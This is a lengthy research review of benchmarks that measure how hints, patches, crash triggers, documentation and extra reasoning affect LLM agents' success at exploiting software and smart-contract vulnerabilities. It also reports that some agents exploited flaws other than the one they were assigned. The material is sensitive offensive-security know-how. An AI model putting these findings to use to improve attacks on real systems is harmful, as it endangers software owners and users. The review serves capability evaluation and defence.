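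Even when given a location and a cause, GPT-4.1 failed on nine out of ten flaws, in part because it still had to construct the input. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both did best when the known triggering input was under 10 bytes. They succeeded only around 10% of the time when it was over 100 bytes, which was the case for about two-thirds of the flaws. A stack trace shows which functions a long file has to pass through, but the agent must still write a file that gets through all of them.

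These rates are out of date. The best result in the 2025 paper was 22.0% at level 1, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 flaws. By May 2026, Wang and colleagues were using Claude Opus 4.6 to write triggering inputs for flaws that lacked them, citing its strong results on CyberGym. Newer scores are hard to compare with the old ones, or with each other. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on models trained for security work, compares its own models' scores with figures that other developers reported for theirs. Its agents also had no fixed limit on turns, while the 2025 agents had to stop after 100. A CyberGym score quoted without a level probably refers to level 1, the benchmark's main task.

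*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) built a similar scale from 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. At the lowest level, the agent has the code and a running copy of the system but no information about any flaw. The next level adds the standard category of the weakness, such as a missing permission check. At the highest level, the agent receives the details of one specific flaw and has to exploit it.

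Success rose as the agents received more information. Given up to three attempts at each of 40 flaws, Codex running OpenAI's o3 model succeeded on five (12.5%) with no information and 19 (47.5%) with the full details. No agent exceeded 12.5% with no information, so the results with full details separated the agents more clearly. The researchers expect the levels with less information to become more useful as agents improve.

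At the top of the scale, the agent receives the hint, the program that will check its exploit, and any other details it needs. For example, one flaw let a user of an AI development platform delete another user's project. With full information, the agent was told which project to delete and could read the test for success. With no information, it had to find the flaw, choose a project, and write its own demonstration. The rise from five flaws to 19 therefore reflects the benefit of a clearly defined goal as well as the hint.

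### Hints about smart contracts

The largest published effect of hints on exploitation by recent models comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in these contracts. To exploit a flaw, an agent must drain a contract's funds on a private test blockchain. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, hints about a flaw's location raised the exploit success rate from 63% to 96% and the repair rate from 39% to 94%.

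The exploit test had only 24 flaws and the repair test 45, according to *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, a blog post by the security company Cantina. The exploit rates match 15 and 23 flaws out of 24, although agents could also earn partial credit for draining some of the money. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) quotes slightly different rates from another version of the EVMbench paper, 65.2% and 95.7%, which match 15 and 22 flaws out of 23. By McNemar's test, the p-value is at most about 0.02 for the first pair of rates and 0.04 for the second. The evidence is a little weaker than those values suggest, because the 24 flaws were spread over only 16 tasks and flaws in the same task aren't independent.

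Sources differ on which model the experiment used. Cantina names GPT-5.3, while Peng and colleagues attribute a repair score achieved with hints to GPT-5.2. The exploit rate without hints was 63% in this experiment, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72% without hints in the main test, which suggests that the experiment used a different model.

The hints also varied in strength. Cantina reports a repair rate of 93.9% and an exploit rate of 73.8% with a "medium" hint, which identified the broken mechanism. The repair rate matches The Decoder's 94%, but the exploit rate is far below 96%, so the higher figure probably came from a stronger hint. That hint may have explained part of the attack as well as the location. If so, the full rise from 63% to 96% overstates how much a location alone helps.

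Success rates without hints varied by almost as much as hints changed them. When Peng and colleagues repeated the exploit test, mostly with one run per setting, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 41% to 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it. GPT-5.2 scored 17% to 38%. The rise from 63% to 96% should therefore not be added to a starting rate from another experiment.

The auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the full EVMbench dataset and judged that at least four issues labelled "high severity" can't be exploited in practice. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now lists 117 flaws and a top exploit score of 71.0%, down from 120 and 72.2% in earlier accounts. These changes are too small to affect the comparison with hints much.

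### Repairing a known flaw and exploiting it

The medium hint improved repairs by about 55 percentage points and exploits by about 11. One reason is that the agents already did better on exploits, so they had less room to improve there. An attacker can stop at the first flaw that yields money, while a repair has to fix the specific flaw that the grader tests. OpenAI adds that agents do best at exploitation because the goal is explicit, and they can keep trying until the funds are gone.

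But even with the hint, exploits seem to have required more work than repairs. Agents that knew the mechanism still failed on about a quarter of the exploits, compared with 6% of the repairs. BountyBench found a similar gap when agents received the details of a flaw. Codex with o3 repaired 90% and exploited 47.5%, and Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. A repair may need only one added check once the programmer knows where to put it, while exploiting the same flaw may require an agent to log in as the right user, put the system in the right state, and send several requests in order.

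The gap between repairing and exploiting flaws depends partly on the agent software. Zhang and colleagues also built simpler agents that had only a command line, without the editing tools in Codex and Claude Code. Those agents repaired 35% to 60% of the flaws and exploited 37.5% to 67.5%, so they were not generally better at repairs. Good editing tools may explain some of why repairing a known flaw seems easier than exploiting it.

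The EVMbench researchers concluded from the hint experiment and their other results that the main bottleneck is finding flaws, rather than repairing or exploiting them. Peng and colleagues dispute this. They collected 22 real thefts from smart contracts, all of which happened after the models they tested were released. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could be graded. In a separate test, five agents each tried to exploit all 22 flaws without hints. They had up to six hours per flaw and a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft. None of the 110 attempts made a profit.

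None of those attempts succeeded, even though several of the same models could find half or more of the flaws. This suggests that exploiting a flaw is hard even after an agent has found it. The agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan. They often knew too little about the other contracts that the target depended on, gave up after repeated failures, or couldn't combine the loans, approvals and transfers that the theft required.

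Still, the result doesn't show that hints would be useless on these targets. Peng and colleagues ran the search and exploit tests separately, so an agent that identified a flaw in one run may have missed it in the other. Repeating the 110 attempts with the location supplied would show whether hints help. The two studies suggest that a location hint helps most when the rest of the attack is short, as it was for many of EVMbench's selected flaws.

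### Starting from a working trigger

ExploitGym removes even more of the search, because its agents start with an input that triggers the flaw, as well as the description and source code. More than half of its 898 tasks are flaws in ordinary programs, drawn mainly from CyberGym's collection, where producing a triggering input completes the task. ExploitGym's success rates therefore measure how often an agent can turn a known trigger into control of the program, not how often it could have found the flaw.

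| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Exploited the given flaw | Took the secret by any route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
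| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

Most of the models exploited fewer than 2% of the flaws, even though they had the material that CyberGym's agents struggled to produce. When Wang and colleagues raised the time limit from two hours to six, Claude Opus 4.6 still stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 exploits. Mythos Preview continued to find new ones well after the second hour.

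Not every task has a known working exploit, so some failures may have been unavoidable. In V8, agents did better on flaws that people had reported than on those found by fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with huge numbers of random inputs. Wang and colleagues say this is because the flaws people report are more severe. A benchmark built from fuzzer crashes may therefore make agents look worse at exploitation than they are.

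Triggers also vary in usefulness. GPT-5.4 received one for V8 that crashed only a debugging build and caused a harmless error in the normal build. The agent had to work out the underlying bug and write a different input before it could corrupt any memory, so the trigger served mainly as a location hint.

Agents didn't always exploit the flaw they were given. GPT-5.5 took the secret on 210 tasks, but on 90 of them it used another route, usually a different flaw. Most often, an agent studying the supplied flaw noticed a more powerful one nearby. Wang and colleagues exclude these cases from their main success rate because they want to know whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw. For a defender worried about a break-in, the total of 210 is more relevant. The supplied context may also have helped in some of the excluded cases by leading the agent to a weak part of the program.

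All these results come from programs with standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 again and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. The models would probably have failed some of these tasks on a second attempt even with the defences off. However, the supplied triggers show how to cause the fault but seldom how to get past a defence, so the agents had to work that out themselves.

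Wang and colleagues used the same starting material for all their main results, so these show how much work remains after the trigger but not how much the trigger helped. Wijayadi and colleagues' results suggest that a trigger isn't always essential. Codex exploited 20% of their tasks without one, compared with about 14% of ExploitGym's ordinary programs with one. But in Wijayadi and colleagues' test, Codex used a newer model and had the patched program, and the flaws were different.

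An open-source patch can give an attacker a trigger as well as a location. Google keeps its fuzzer's crashing inputs for V8 private, so Wang and colleagues took triggers from the tests that programmers had published alongside the fixes.

### Nudges that carry no information

Extra text can help an agent even when it contains nothing about the target. Lee and Brumley tested this on ExploitBench, where every agent already had a description and the patch. In a second set of runs, the software that controlled the agent also sent it three kinds of automatic message: an instruction to submit what it had after 50 turns without a submission, a warning when three-quarters of its turns were gone, and a request to continue if it stopped early. The control software and tools were otherwise the same.

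The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached the upper tiers of the scale in at least one of three runs:

| Model | Memory access inside the sandbox, without and with nudges | Beyond the sandbox | Control of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
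| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

GPT-5.5 gained a net nine flaws in the first column, which is unlikely to be chance unless at least five flaws changed in the opposite direction. The messages may have prompted it to submit partial results that it would otherwise have kept working on, or to continue when it would have stopped. They didn't help it get beyond the sandbox. Gemini did much worse with the messages, but connections to the model also failed about three times as often and ended many runs early, so the drop can't be attributed to the messages alone.

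A hint often arrives as an instruction, and an agent that reads "the fault is in this function" may also take it as encouragement to keep going. If a message with no technical content can add nine flaws at one tier, a fair test of a location hint needs a control group that receives a similar message without the location.

Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, without the nudges. GPT-5.5 gained memory access inside the sandbox on 20 flaws, almost as many as with the nudges, and ran its own code on one. The average run cost $10, compared with $51 in the researchers' software. Like the nudges, Codex added no information about V8. In every version of the test, GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox on no more than two flaws, even though it had the patch.

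## Documentation, setup information and earlier exploits

A vulnerability description explains what is wrong with a program. Documentation covers how to install the program, configure it and call its functions. The badge program's manual wouldn't mention the missing check, but it might list the badge types and show how to write a valid date. An attacker needs those details to write a malicious file that the program will accept.

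Documentation can help an agent set up vulnerable software and use it correctly. An agent that starts with only source code has to build a running copy of the vulnerable version before it can test anything. CVE-GENIE has to handle both setup and use, but agents in CyberBinGym received working programs, so they only had to use them correctly.

### Building the target and attacking it

CVE-GENIE uses several agents to install the vulnerable software, write the exploit, and write a program that checks whether the exploit works. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* describes a trial on 60 recent CVEs, in which the best model for the installation step set up the software for 32. The system then exploited 16 of those 32 and wrote a correct checking program for 15. More CVEs failed at installation (28) than at the exploit stage (16).

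Setup was also a major obstacle in the full test, where CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 each. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) lists 110 of the failures as setup failures, 198 as running out of time or money, and 52 as other technical errors. CVE-GENIE's developers report that about 41% of the runs that overspent got stuck while building the project and about 59% while writing the exploit. If that split holds for all 198, setup problems account for roughly 190 of the 413 failures.

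Missing documentation caused some of the failures. The README file for Discourse, a program for running online forums, only links to instructions on other websites, which the agents couldn't open. They used up their budgets exploring the code and never built a working copy for any of the Discourse flaws. Documentation can also be wrong, as in the Lunary project, whose README gave incorrect locations for essential configuration files. The models overlooked such errors until the developers added an agent to inspect each project before installation.

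FORGE, Shaikh's own system, writes a small web application that uses the vulnerable package and attacks that application, so it doesn't have to build the original project. On 603 flaws from CVE-GENIE's collection, it got 424 applications running and at least triggered the flaw in 409 of them. It triggered 72% of the flaws that CVE-GENIE had reproduced and 63% of those that CVE-GENIE had not, so many of CVE-GENIE's failures probably had little to do with how hard the flaws were to exploit.

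The comparison favours FORGE, though. FORGE designs its applications to reveal error messages and contain data worth stealing, and they have no login system or other production defences. An AI judge decides whether an attack worked, and an attack only has to trigger the flaw to count as a success. FORGE also used a newer model.

A failure to build a test copy is weak evidence about the safety of software that is already running. An attacker who can't install Discourse can still send requests to someone else's Discourse forum, but has no private copy to practise on.

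### CVE-GENIE with less information

CVE-GENIE's developers tested which information the system needed by removing parts of the records for 15 CVEs it had reproduced with full information. The system always had the source code and was run three times on each CVE.

| Material supplied with the source code | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Description, advisory, PoC and patch | 15 of 15 |
| No advisory or PoC | 11 of 15 |
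| No patch | 10 of 15 |
| Description only | 9 of 15 |

Agents that failed without the patch searched the code too widely and ran out of budget. Agents that failed without the advisory had more trouble setting up the software and checking the result than writing the exploit. Advisories often list the required versions of other software and the conditions under which the flaw appears, so they partly serve as setup instructions.

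CVE-GENIE reproduced one flaw in a Python library without the advisory in nine minutes for $0.67. With only the description, its first run failed and its second succeeded, for a total of 20 minutes and $4.50. The run without the advisory had the patch, which included a test that closely resembled the missing PoC, so removing an advisory doesn't always remove the exploit it contains.

Some of the drop from 15 to nine may be due to chance, because the developers chose CVEs that CVE-GENIE had already reproduced. A flaw that CVE-GENIE reproduces only some of the time could enter the set after a lucky run, and a later attempt could then fail even with the same material.

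How much this matters depends on how often CVE-GENIE had succeeded on each flaw, which the paper leaves unclear. It describes the 15 flaws as "reproduced consistently" in the first three rounds of an earlier test. But it also says the developers reran only the failures in that test. If so, one success was enough for a flaw to qualify.

Suppose that one success was enough, and that CVE-GENIE had a 30% chance of reproducing each flaw per attempt with full information. Three new attempts would then succeed at least once on 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the flaws. That is about 10 of the 15, as many as it reproduced without the patch, so chance alone could explain the drop. The 30% is invented, and probably too low for flaws that the developers call "easier". If CVE-GENIE had reproduced every flaw three times in a row, its success rates would probably be much higher. At 80% per attempt, it would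 fail three times in a row on fewer than 1% of flaws, and chance could explain almost none of the drop.

McNemar's test gives p-values of 0.125 without the advisory, 0.0625 without the patch and about 0.03 with the description alone. But the test assumes that chance is equally likely to move a result in either direction, and here every flaw started with a successful exploit, so results could only get worse. Even the lowest p-value therefore overstates the evidence.

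In another experiment on the same 15 CVEs, the developers supplied all the material but removed the agent that organises it into a summary, and CVE-GENIE again reproduced only nine. This is a further reason for caution, because badly organised information may be almost as unhelpful as missing information, or CVE-GENIE may reproduce several of the 15 only some of the time. Running each CVE three more times with full information would help to distinguish these explanations, and would cost about $125 at $2.77 per run.

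### Examples of how to call the software

The best evidence on documentation comes from *PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2025), which tested a system of the same name on 560 flaws in npm packages (reusable JavaScript code). The system starts with a vulnerability report and the package's code. It identifies the function an attacker would call, traces how input travels from there to the flaw, and asks GPT-4o-mini for an exploit. It then runs the exploit and can request up to 30 revisions.

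PoCGen also collects examples of the function in normal use. Some come from the package's test files, where programmers call the function to check that it works, and others from code samples in the documentation. Simsek and colleagues measured what these examples contributed by removing them:

| Material in the prompt | Exploits for 560 flaws |
|---|---|
| Everything | 395 (71%) |
| No exploits for similar flaws | 375 (67%) |
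| No usage examples | 196 (35%) |

Removing the usage examples halved the number of exploits, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The model still had the report and the code that leads to the flaw, but apparently it often failed to call the function correctly. An example shows what kind of input the function takes and what the program must set up first. PoCGen drops the examples from later prompts once the model calls the function correctly, so they were evidently included to teach the call.

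The exact size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version of the paper reported 432 exploits with all the context, 402 without similar exploits, and the same 196 without usage examples. The first two figures later fell but the last did not, so the researchers may not have repeated the test without usage examples. The earlier version also listed the 196 as 39%, although it is 35% of 560. If the percentage was right and the count was wrong, the number of exploits was about 218, still far below 395.

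Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found in *PoCEvolve* that PoCGen's automatic check accepted some false exploits for command injection. With a corrected check, PoCGen succeeded on about 361 of 559 flaws (64.6%). Even if the correction removed 34 exploits from the full system's total and none from the total for the version without usage examples, the full system would still have about 165 more.

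The result may not apply to current agents, which can open the test files themselves. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger one might work out the right call from the source code. Simsek and colleagues also removed tests and documentation together, so good tests might help as much with a poor manual as with a good one.

### The same system with a stronger model

PoCEvolve extends PoCGen to flaws that have a public patch but no detailed report. Such flaws are common. Tran and colleagues examined 26,803 CVEs and found that programmers had committed the fix before public disclosure in 97.1% of cases, with a median gap of 18 days. About 70% of the patches included no test files, so the patch alone often has no example of how to trigger the flaw.

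The system infers a report from the patch and passes it to PoCGen, which collects usage examples as before. When the attempts fail, another step examines them and rewrites the model's instructions. Tran and colleagues tested this on 190 flaws with two models. They also tried a simpler version that gives the model the patch and material from the package, without PoCGen's analysis.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.7-Plus |
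|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| Model alone, with rewriting | 28.4% | 85.3% |
| PoCGen | 48.4% | 64.2% |
| PoCEvolve (PoCGen with rewriting) | 58.4% | 79.5% |

PoCGen's preparation more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's success rate, but Qwen did better without it. All four methods could use the package's documentation and usage examples, so the results don't measure the value of that material. They do suggest that a stronger model depends less on another program to select the material.

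Command injection may explain most of the reversal. PoCGen with Qwen exploited only about three of the 28 command injection flaws. Qwen alone exploited 26 more flaws overall, and command injection could account for up to 25 of that difference. PoCGen may therefore have done worse only on this type of flaw.

When Tran and colleagues supplied vulnerability reports, PoCEvolve succeeded on 71.7% of 559 flaws with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 58.4% of 190 flaws that had no reports. The difference can't be attributed to the reports because the two sets contain different flaws. Path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, makes up 30% of the larger set but only 5% of the smaller one.

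In the rewriting step, a model estimates how useful each of eight kinds of context, including usage examples and similar exploits, would be in correcting a failed attempt. Tran and colleagues didn't rerun the system without usage examples or without similar exploits, so of the two studies, only PoCGen's experiment isolates the effect of usage examples.

### What earlier exploits add

An earlier exploit for the same flaw may need only small changes to work on a new target, while one for a similar flaw provides a pattern to adapt.

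PoCGen's results suggest that examples from similar flaws help a little. When Simsek and colleagues removed them, PoCGen produced a net 20 fewer exploits across 560 flaws. By McNemar's test, that drop is significant at the 5% level unless more than about 90 of the flaws changed outcome. The effect may be small because the five types of flaw in the test are well known, and GPT-4o-mini had probably seen many such exploits in training. PoCGen also kept giving the model a template with the basic structure of an exploit. Examples might help more with an unusual flaw, or with memory attacks, where many agents only manage to cause a crash.

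CVE-GENIE's results are harder to interpret because its developers report two sets of figures that are difficult to reconcile. For the 25 most common types of flaw in the full test, CVE-GENIE reproduced 178 of 319 flaws (56%) when the advisory included a PoC and 117 of 271 (43%) when it didn't. But 231 of all 428 reproduced flaws had no PoC, although only about 49% of the whole collection lacked one. Those totals imply a higher success rate without a PoC (about 56%) than with one (about 46%). Flaws with a published PoC may also differ from the rest in other ways.

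FORGE records which installation mistakes it made with a package and which attacks failed, and supplies these notes when it meets the same package or type of flaw again. Shaikh reports that FORGE avoided 48.0% of the recorded installation mistakes on the next flaw in the same package, and 95.5% of the recorded failed attacks on the next flaw of the same type.

These percentages don't show that the notes helped, because an agent without them would also avoid many of the mistakes. Attacks can fail in many ways, and an agent working on a different program may have no reason to repeat a particular mistake. Shaikh acknowledges that the results are observational and leaves a comparison with empty notes to future work.

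### Build instructions in repair experiments

Software repair is a rough analogy for the effect of setup instructions. Le and colleagues saw a 20-point gain on C and C++ bugs when they supplied build and test instructions, but they counted every repair that stopped the crash, whether or not it fixed the flaw. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reports that the newest model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the tests written by the project's programmers only about 61% of the time. The gain in correct repairs could therefore have been smaller than 20 points.

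Build instructions may also matter less for exploits than for repairs. An agent repairing a program has to rebuild it after every change, but an attacking agent can build it once, or skip the build if someone supplies a running copy. The analogy with repair fits CVE-GENIE best, since it has to install each project from scratch.

### An experiment that would isolate documentation

PoCGen's test is strong evidence that usage examples can help a weak model, but it combines documentation with test files and doesn't cover installation. CVE-GENIE's test covers installation, but it removes whole advisories, which also contain information about the flaw.

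A better experiment on usage information would give an agent the same description, source code and running target in four conditions: with manuals only, with test files only, with both, and with neither. The researchers would have to keep the agent from accessing the withheld files. With PoCGen, three runs on all 560 flaws in all four conditions would cost about $134 using GPT-4o-mini, at about $0.02 per flaw, or nearer $500 using Qwen3.7-Plus.

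Setup information needs a separate comparison. One group of agents would receive a running copy of the software, another would build it with correct installation instructions, and a third would build it without instructions. Researchers would record whether each failure came before or after the software was running. If agents with instructions got the software running more often than agents without them, but exploited the same share of running copies, the instructions would have helped only with setup.

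## When more context stops helping

Usage examples roughly doubled the number of exploits PoCGen wrote, but a vulnerability description made no measurable difference to Codex once it had the patched program. Extra context can also lower the success rate. The most direct experiments on this involve a much simpler task than attacking a program, where researchers could add a single sentence at a time.

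### Adding one sentence or two

In *Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information* (2024), Liguori, Improta and colleagues trained six small models to translate English descriptions into assembly. People who describe code often leave out whatever the previous sentence made clear, but "increment it" has no definite translation unless it is clear what "it" refers to. In one example, the description referred only to "the result" of an earlier step, and a model wrote a meaningless placeholder instead of the storage location.

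The researchers collected 2,167 pairs of descriptions and code from 20 published shellcodes and an existing set of 510 longer extracts. Of the descriptions, 963 had no earlier sentence with them and often lacked details. Another 360 came with one earlier sentence needed to understand them, and 238 came with two. The remaining 606 came with one or two unrelated earlier sentences. The researchers trained the models on examples of each kind and tested them on new examples. The table shows how often the output matched the reference code exactly.

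| Model | No context | One related sentence | Two related | One unrelated | Two unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 46.0% | 61.1% | 47.9% | 30.2% | 35.7% |
| CodeT5+ | 59.4% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 45.4% | 47.3% |
| PLBart | 7.4% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| CodeGen | 30.9% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 61.8% | 50.8% |
| CodeGPT | 16.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 46.8% | 37.0% |
| CodeParrot | 21.8% | 27.7% | 21.0% | 54.4% | 34.2% |
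| Average | 30.3% | 39.0% | 33.4% | 42.6% | 35.4% |

Adding one related sentence as context helped every model, but adding a second cancelled much of the average gain. Liguori and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal amount of context. But the training data included 180 examples with one related sentence and only 81 with two, so the drop may reflect too few training examples rather than too much context.

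Oddly, an irrelevant sentence helped more on average than a relevant one. CodeBERT and CodeT5+ lost about 16 and 14 percentage points, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the models could filter out unnecessary context doesn't hold for them. CodeGen, CodeGPT and CodeParrot each gained more than 30 points. These three predict text from left to right, and the researchers suggest that this design lets them give an unrelated sentence little weight. That could explain why the sentence did no harm, but not why it helped.

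The training data may explain more of the gain. Models given one unrelated sentence as context trained on 1,293 examples, while those given no context trained on 770. The descriptions that followed an unrelated sentence may also have been easier to translate, because they had to make sense without it. The researchers had deliberately made many of the stand-alone descriptions vague. A fairer test would give one trained model the same instructions with and without the unrelated sentence.

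The number of items in the test is also unclear. The paper lists between 96 and 166 items for each condition, but none of the six scores without context matches a whole number of items out of 96. All 30 of the models' scores match a whole number of items out of 524.

*Reading between the Lines* (Improta, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) added three larger models that had no special training for the task. Unrelated sentences hurt these models badly. DeepSeek-Coder matched the reference 39.7% of the time without context, 41.0% with one related sentence and 5.7% with one unrelated sentence. Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 32.1% to 5.3% with an unrelated sentence. With four worked examples, an unrelated sentence wasn't as harmful to Qwen2.5-Coder, which fell only to 17.4%, but DeepSeek-Coder still fell to 8.4%.

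The follow-up also checked whether the code did the right thing, since two different instructions can have the same effect. An automatic tool compared the processor and memory states produced by the generated code and the reference code. By this test, DeepSeek-Coder still fell from about 40% to 7.6%, so the drop wasn't only due to the model writing the same operation differently. CodeGen still improved, from 31.0% to 58.2%.

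DeepSeek-Coder's score for shared words fell much less, from about 61 to 52 out of 100. Its answers apparently still contained much of the right code, so it may have translated the unrelated sentence as well as the intended one. But if so, related sentences should have caused the same mistake, and they didn't. Improta and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of training on this specific task.

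Neither experiment gave the models a target program to attack, a flaw to find or a way to run and correct their code. The added sentences clarified an instruction, whereas a patch or a crash report provides information about a target. The results therefore apply only to writing code in the last of the attacker's four steps. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, so the collapse may not occur in the much larger models used in current agents. The experiments do show that the same extra text can help one model and harm another, and that an average can hide this.

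### Repetition, distraction and error

Context is redundant when the system already has the information or can easily get it. That may be why descriptions had mixed effects on agents that could compare the old and patched programs. Repeating information can still be useful. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) describes a system that reproduces known flaws in several stages. It supplies the CVE description again at each stage because the researchers found that models lose or mix up details when they receive too much data.

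Context can also distract a model. In work by Zhao and colleagues, models did worse with whole files than with selected functions. Lotfi and colleagues' system produced up to 480 megabytes of logs while correcting its own code, and they filtered these to little more than errors, warnings and the relevant lines of code before giving them to the model.

Accurate information can still distract an agent. On one CyberBinGym task, Kimi pursued a crash at an internal check. Wijayadi and colleagues point out that passing the crash test can reinforce a bad lead like this, because the test correctly shows a difference between the two versions and the agent therefore keeps working on a flaw it can't exploit.

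Third, context can be wrong or leave out a condition that matters. Lotfi and colleagues found several such cases when they tried to reproduce 102 CVEs from 2020 to 2025. Their system starts with the CVE record, gathers material from the web, sets up the vulnerable software, and writes and tests an exploit. It reproduced 71 of the flaws, some with human help.

According to one CVE entry, a high-definition recording of at least 346 frames would trigger a flaw in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. GPT-4o followed this description and failed, but the system succeeded with a published proof-of-concept file of 519 frames. The researchers suspect that the entry is wrong. However, 346 is the smallest number of full-colour frames that crosses the numerical threshold given in the same entry, so the entry is at least internally consistent. A faulty file could also have caused the failure, because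 the system made mistakes in some runs when it generated its own recordings. Testing a correctly made recording at several lengths would settle the question.

In another case, a correct exploit for sudo, a program that lets users run commands as an administrator, failed because Debian, a type of Linux, had already patched its copy. Debian had added the fix without moving to the newer version of sudo, so the version number was still in the vulnerable range. The exploit worked once the researchers installed a vulnerable version from the original source.

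In a third case, a flaw in the download library libcurl existed only in copies built with a component from Apple. The CVE summary didn't mention this, although the pages it linked to did. The system wrote code that called the right function, but the researchers couldn't build the affected version in their Linux test environment, so they couldn't check the result.

Wrong information can do more harm than missing information. An AI system given no version number has to look for one, but a system given a misleading number may test the wrong program and then waste time rewriting an exploit that already works. The cases don't show how often this happens. The researchers attribute 26 of the 31 failures to problems with writing the code, setting up the software or both, and the other five to flaws they couldn't verify, with no separate category for incorrect descriptions.

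### The limit set by later steps

Even accurate context that the system uses well can stop helping, because success also depends on steps that the context doesn't affect. For a single flaw,

P(exploit) = P(locate) × P(trigger once located) × P(exploit once triggered).

Suppose a system locates 30% of flaws, triggers 80% of those it locates, and exploits 20% of those it triggers. These numbers are invented, and triggering here includes getting the input to the flaw. The overall success rate is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 4.8%. A hint that raises the location rate to 90% raises the overall rate to 14.4%. A perfect hint would add only another 1.6 percentage points, for a total of 16%, because the system still fails to exploit most of the flaws it triggers. Doubling the exploitation rate to 40% instead would add 14.4 points.

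The example assumes that the hint doesn't change the later rates, which may not be true. Flaws that a system can locate only with help may also be harder to trigger and exploit, in which case the hint would add less than the formula predicts. A patch can add more if it shows both the flaw's location and the condition that triggers it.

In CyberBinGym, Codex without the patched program completed about one exploit for every 5.5 flaws it recovered. With the patched program, it recovered 18 flaws and completed five exploits. The earlier rate would have produced about 3.3, but the difference is too small to show that the patch also helped Codex turn recovered flaws into exploits.

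The formula treats triggering the intended flaw as a necessary step, so it also leaves out attacks that use a different flaw, as many of GPT-5.5's did in ExploitGym. In CyberBinGym's main evaluation, Codex failed the crash test on two of the 20 tasks it exploited. Codex may have exploited other flaws on those two tasks or submitted poor inputs for the crash test.

Other flaws can greatly reduce the value of a hint. Suppose the program in the invented example has five more flaws, and a system that searches freely has an independent 2% chance of exploiting each. The chance that it gets in by any route is

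1 − 0.952 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 13.9%.

A hint that raises the chance of exploiting the original flaw to 14.4% barely improves the overall chance of success if it leads the system to ignore the other five flaws. If the system keeps looking for those too, its chance of exploiting at least one of the six is about 22.6%. Ignoring other flaws may be why AutoGPT did better in CVE-Bench without a description of the original one.

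### More reasoning with the same material

More time to reason can improve every step in the formula, even though it gives the model no new information about the target. Wijayadi and colleagues measured this by running Codex on 20 tasks with GPT-5.6's extended reasoning off and at maximum. Codex had the old and patched programs in both settings. The table also includes the run without the patched program, which used the same tasks and maximum reasoning.

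| Reasoning | Patched program | Recovered the flaw | Completed an exploit | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 6 | 0 | $2.33 | 22 minutes |
| Maximum | No | 11 | 2 | $36.59 | 2.7 hours |
| Maximum | Yes | 18 | 5 | $31.42 | 2.4 hours |

Reasoning added 12 recoveries and five exploits, while the patched program added seven recoveries and three exploits. For reasoning, McNemar's test gives a p-value of at most about 0.004 for the extra recoveries and 0.0625 for the extra exploits, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

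Both comparisons use the same run, in which Codex had maximum reasoning and both programs, and its result may have been high by chance. If that result is replaced with Codex's average over three runs on what may have been the same tasks, reasoning would still have added about eight recoveries and the patched program about three. The researchers didn't test Codex with both reasoning and the patched program removed, so the experiment can't show whether the patch is more useful to an agent that reasons.

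Including failed attempts, each flaw Codex recovered cost about $8 without reasoning and $35 with it. One attempt with maximum reasoning cost as much as 13 without. Repeated attempts without reasoning might have recovered more flaws, but a system that completed no exploits in 20 tasks might not complete many with more tries.

On one task, Codex with maximum reasoning found that a networking program used a length supplied by an outsider without checking it, and built an exploit. Without extended reasoning, Codex fed large numbers of random inputs to a different part of the program and never reached the flaw. But some of its commands timed out during that run, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only reason why it failed.

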